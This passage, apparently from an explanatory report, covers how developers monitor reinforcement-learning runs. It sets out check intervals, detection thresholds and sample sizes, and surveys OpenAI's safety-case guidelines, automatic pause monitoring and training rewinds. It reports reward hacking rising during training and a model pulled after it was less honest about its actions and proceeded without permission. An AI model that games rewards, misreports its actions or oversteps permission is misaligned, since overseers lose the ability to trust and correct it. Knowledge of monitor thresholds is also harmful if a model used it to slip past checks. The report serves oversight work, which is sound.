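The intervals between checks depend on how fast a behaviour can change. In the simple growth model with k = 0.1, hacking rises from 1% to 50% in 46 steps, so a check every 100 steps could miss the whole rise. Counting exploits in the training rollouts needs no extra sampling, and the count can trigger the slower checks early. Scheduled changes, such as new prompts or a higher length limit, are also good times for an extra check.

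The threshold of nine cases is high enough to keep false alarms rare over repeated checks. Suppose the starting model showed no misaligned actions in 3,000 scenarios, so its true rate is probably at most 0.1%. If the rate is exactly 0.1% and stays there, a later check of 3,000 scenarios will find three cases on average, and nine or more about 0.4% of the time. Over ten checks, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. The threshold would detect a true rate of 0.5% in 96% of checks, but a rate of 0.3% in only 54%. A developer who considers 0.3% unacceptable needs a larger sample, or a lower threshold with more false alarms.

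Developers should set the thresholds before the run because a rising reward makes it tempting to explain away a bad result. They should also choose an action for each threshold, such as pausing the run, reading the flagged answers or returning to an earlier checkpoint.

The schedule, including the measurements before the run, requires about 112,000 answers, or 15% as many as the training. More than half of these are for the coverage check, and without it the figure is below 7%. Past failures are a good source of scenarios. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying internal situations in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions, and a developer could replay such situations at every checkpoint.

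### What developers say they do

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a training run is acceptably safe, for the reinforcement-learning stage only. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. They also recommend hiding models' written reasoning from automated graders and using monitoring that can pause a run automatically. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, lists further elements, including alignment tests on saved models, analysis of prior runs and the ability to roll back. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, so the guidelines do not show what it already does in every run.

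Most of these measures detect a change after it has happened and limit the damage, without requiring a prediction in advance. Analysis of prior runs could support a forecast, but neither account describes OpenAI predicting how far a behaviour will drift and later comparing the prediction with the result.

OpenAI came closest to forecasting in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it was first conducting smaller training runs and evaluations to assess model behaviour and validate its safeguards. Using small runs as evidence about a large one calls for caution when the models differ, because Qwen and Gemma gave opposite results, but small runs of the same model family may be a better guide.

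The same article describes how automated systems continuously monitor the model's activity during training that involves tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. In November, OpenAI added that it evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, and that a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

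Such checks led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to thezvi's account of a Wall Street Journal interview. The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI had already paid for the training when it cancelled the release, and it hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model.

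According to thezvi, Anthropic's risk report describes rewinding the training of its Mythos model because of a serious alignment mistake. Rewinding requires a check that finds the problem and a checkpoint saved before the problem began, but not a forecast.
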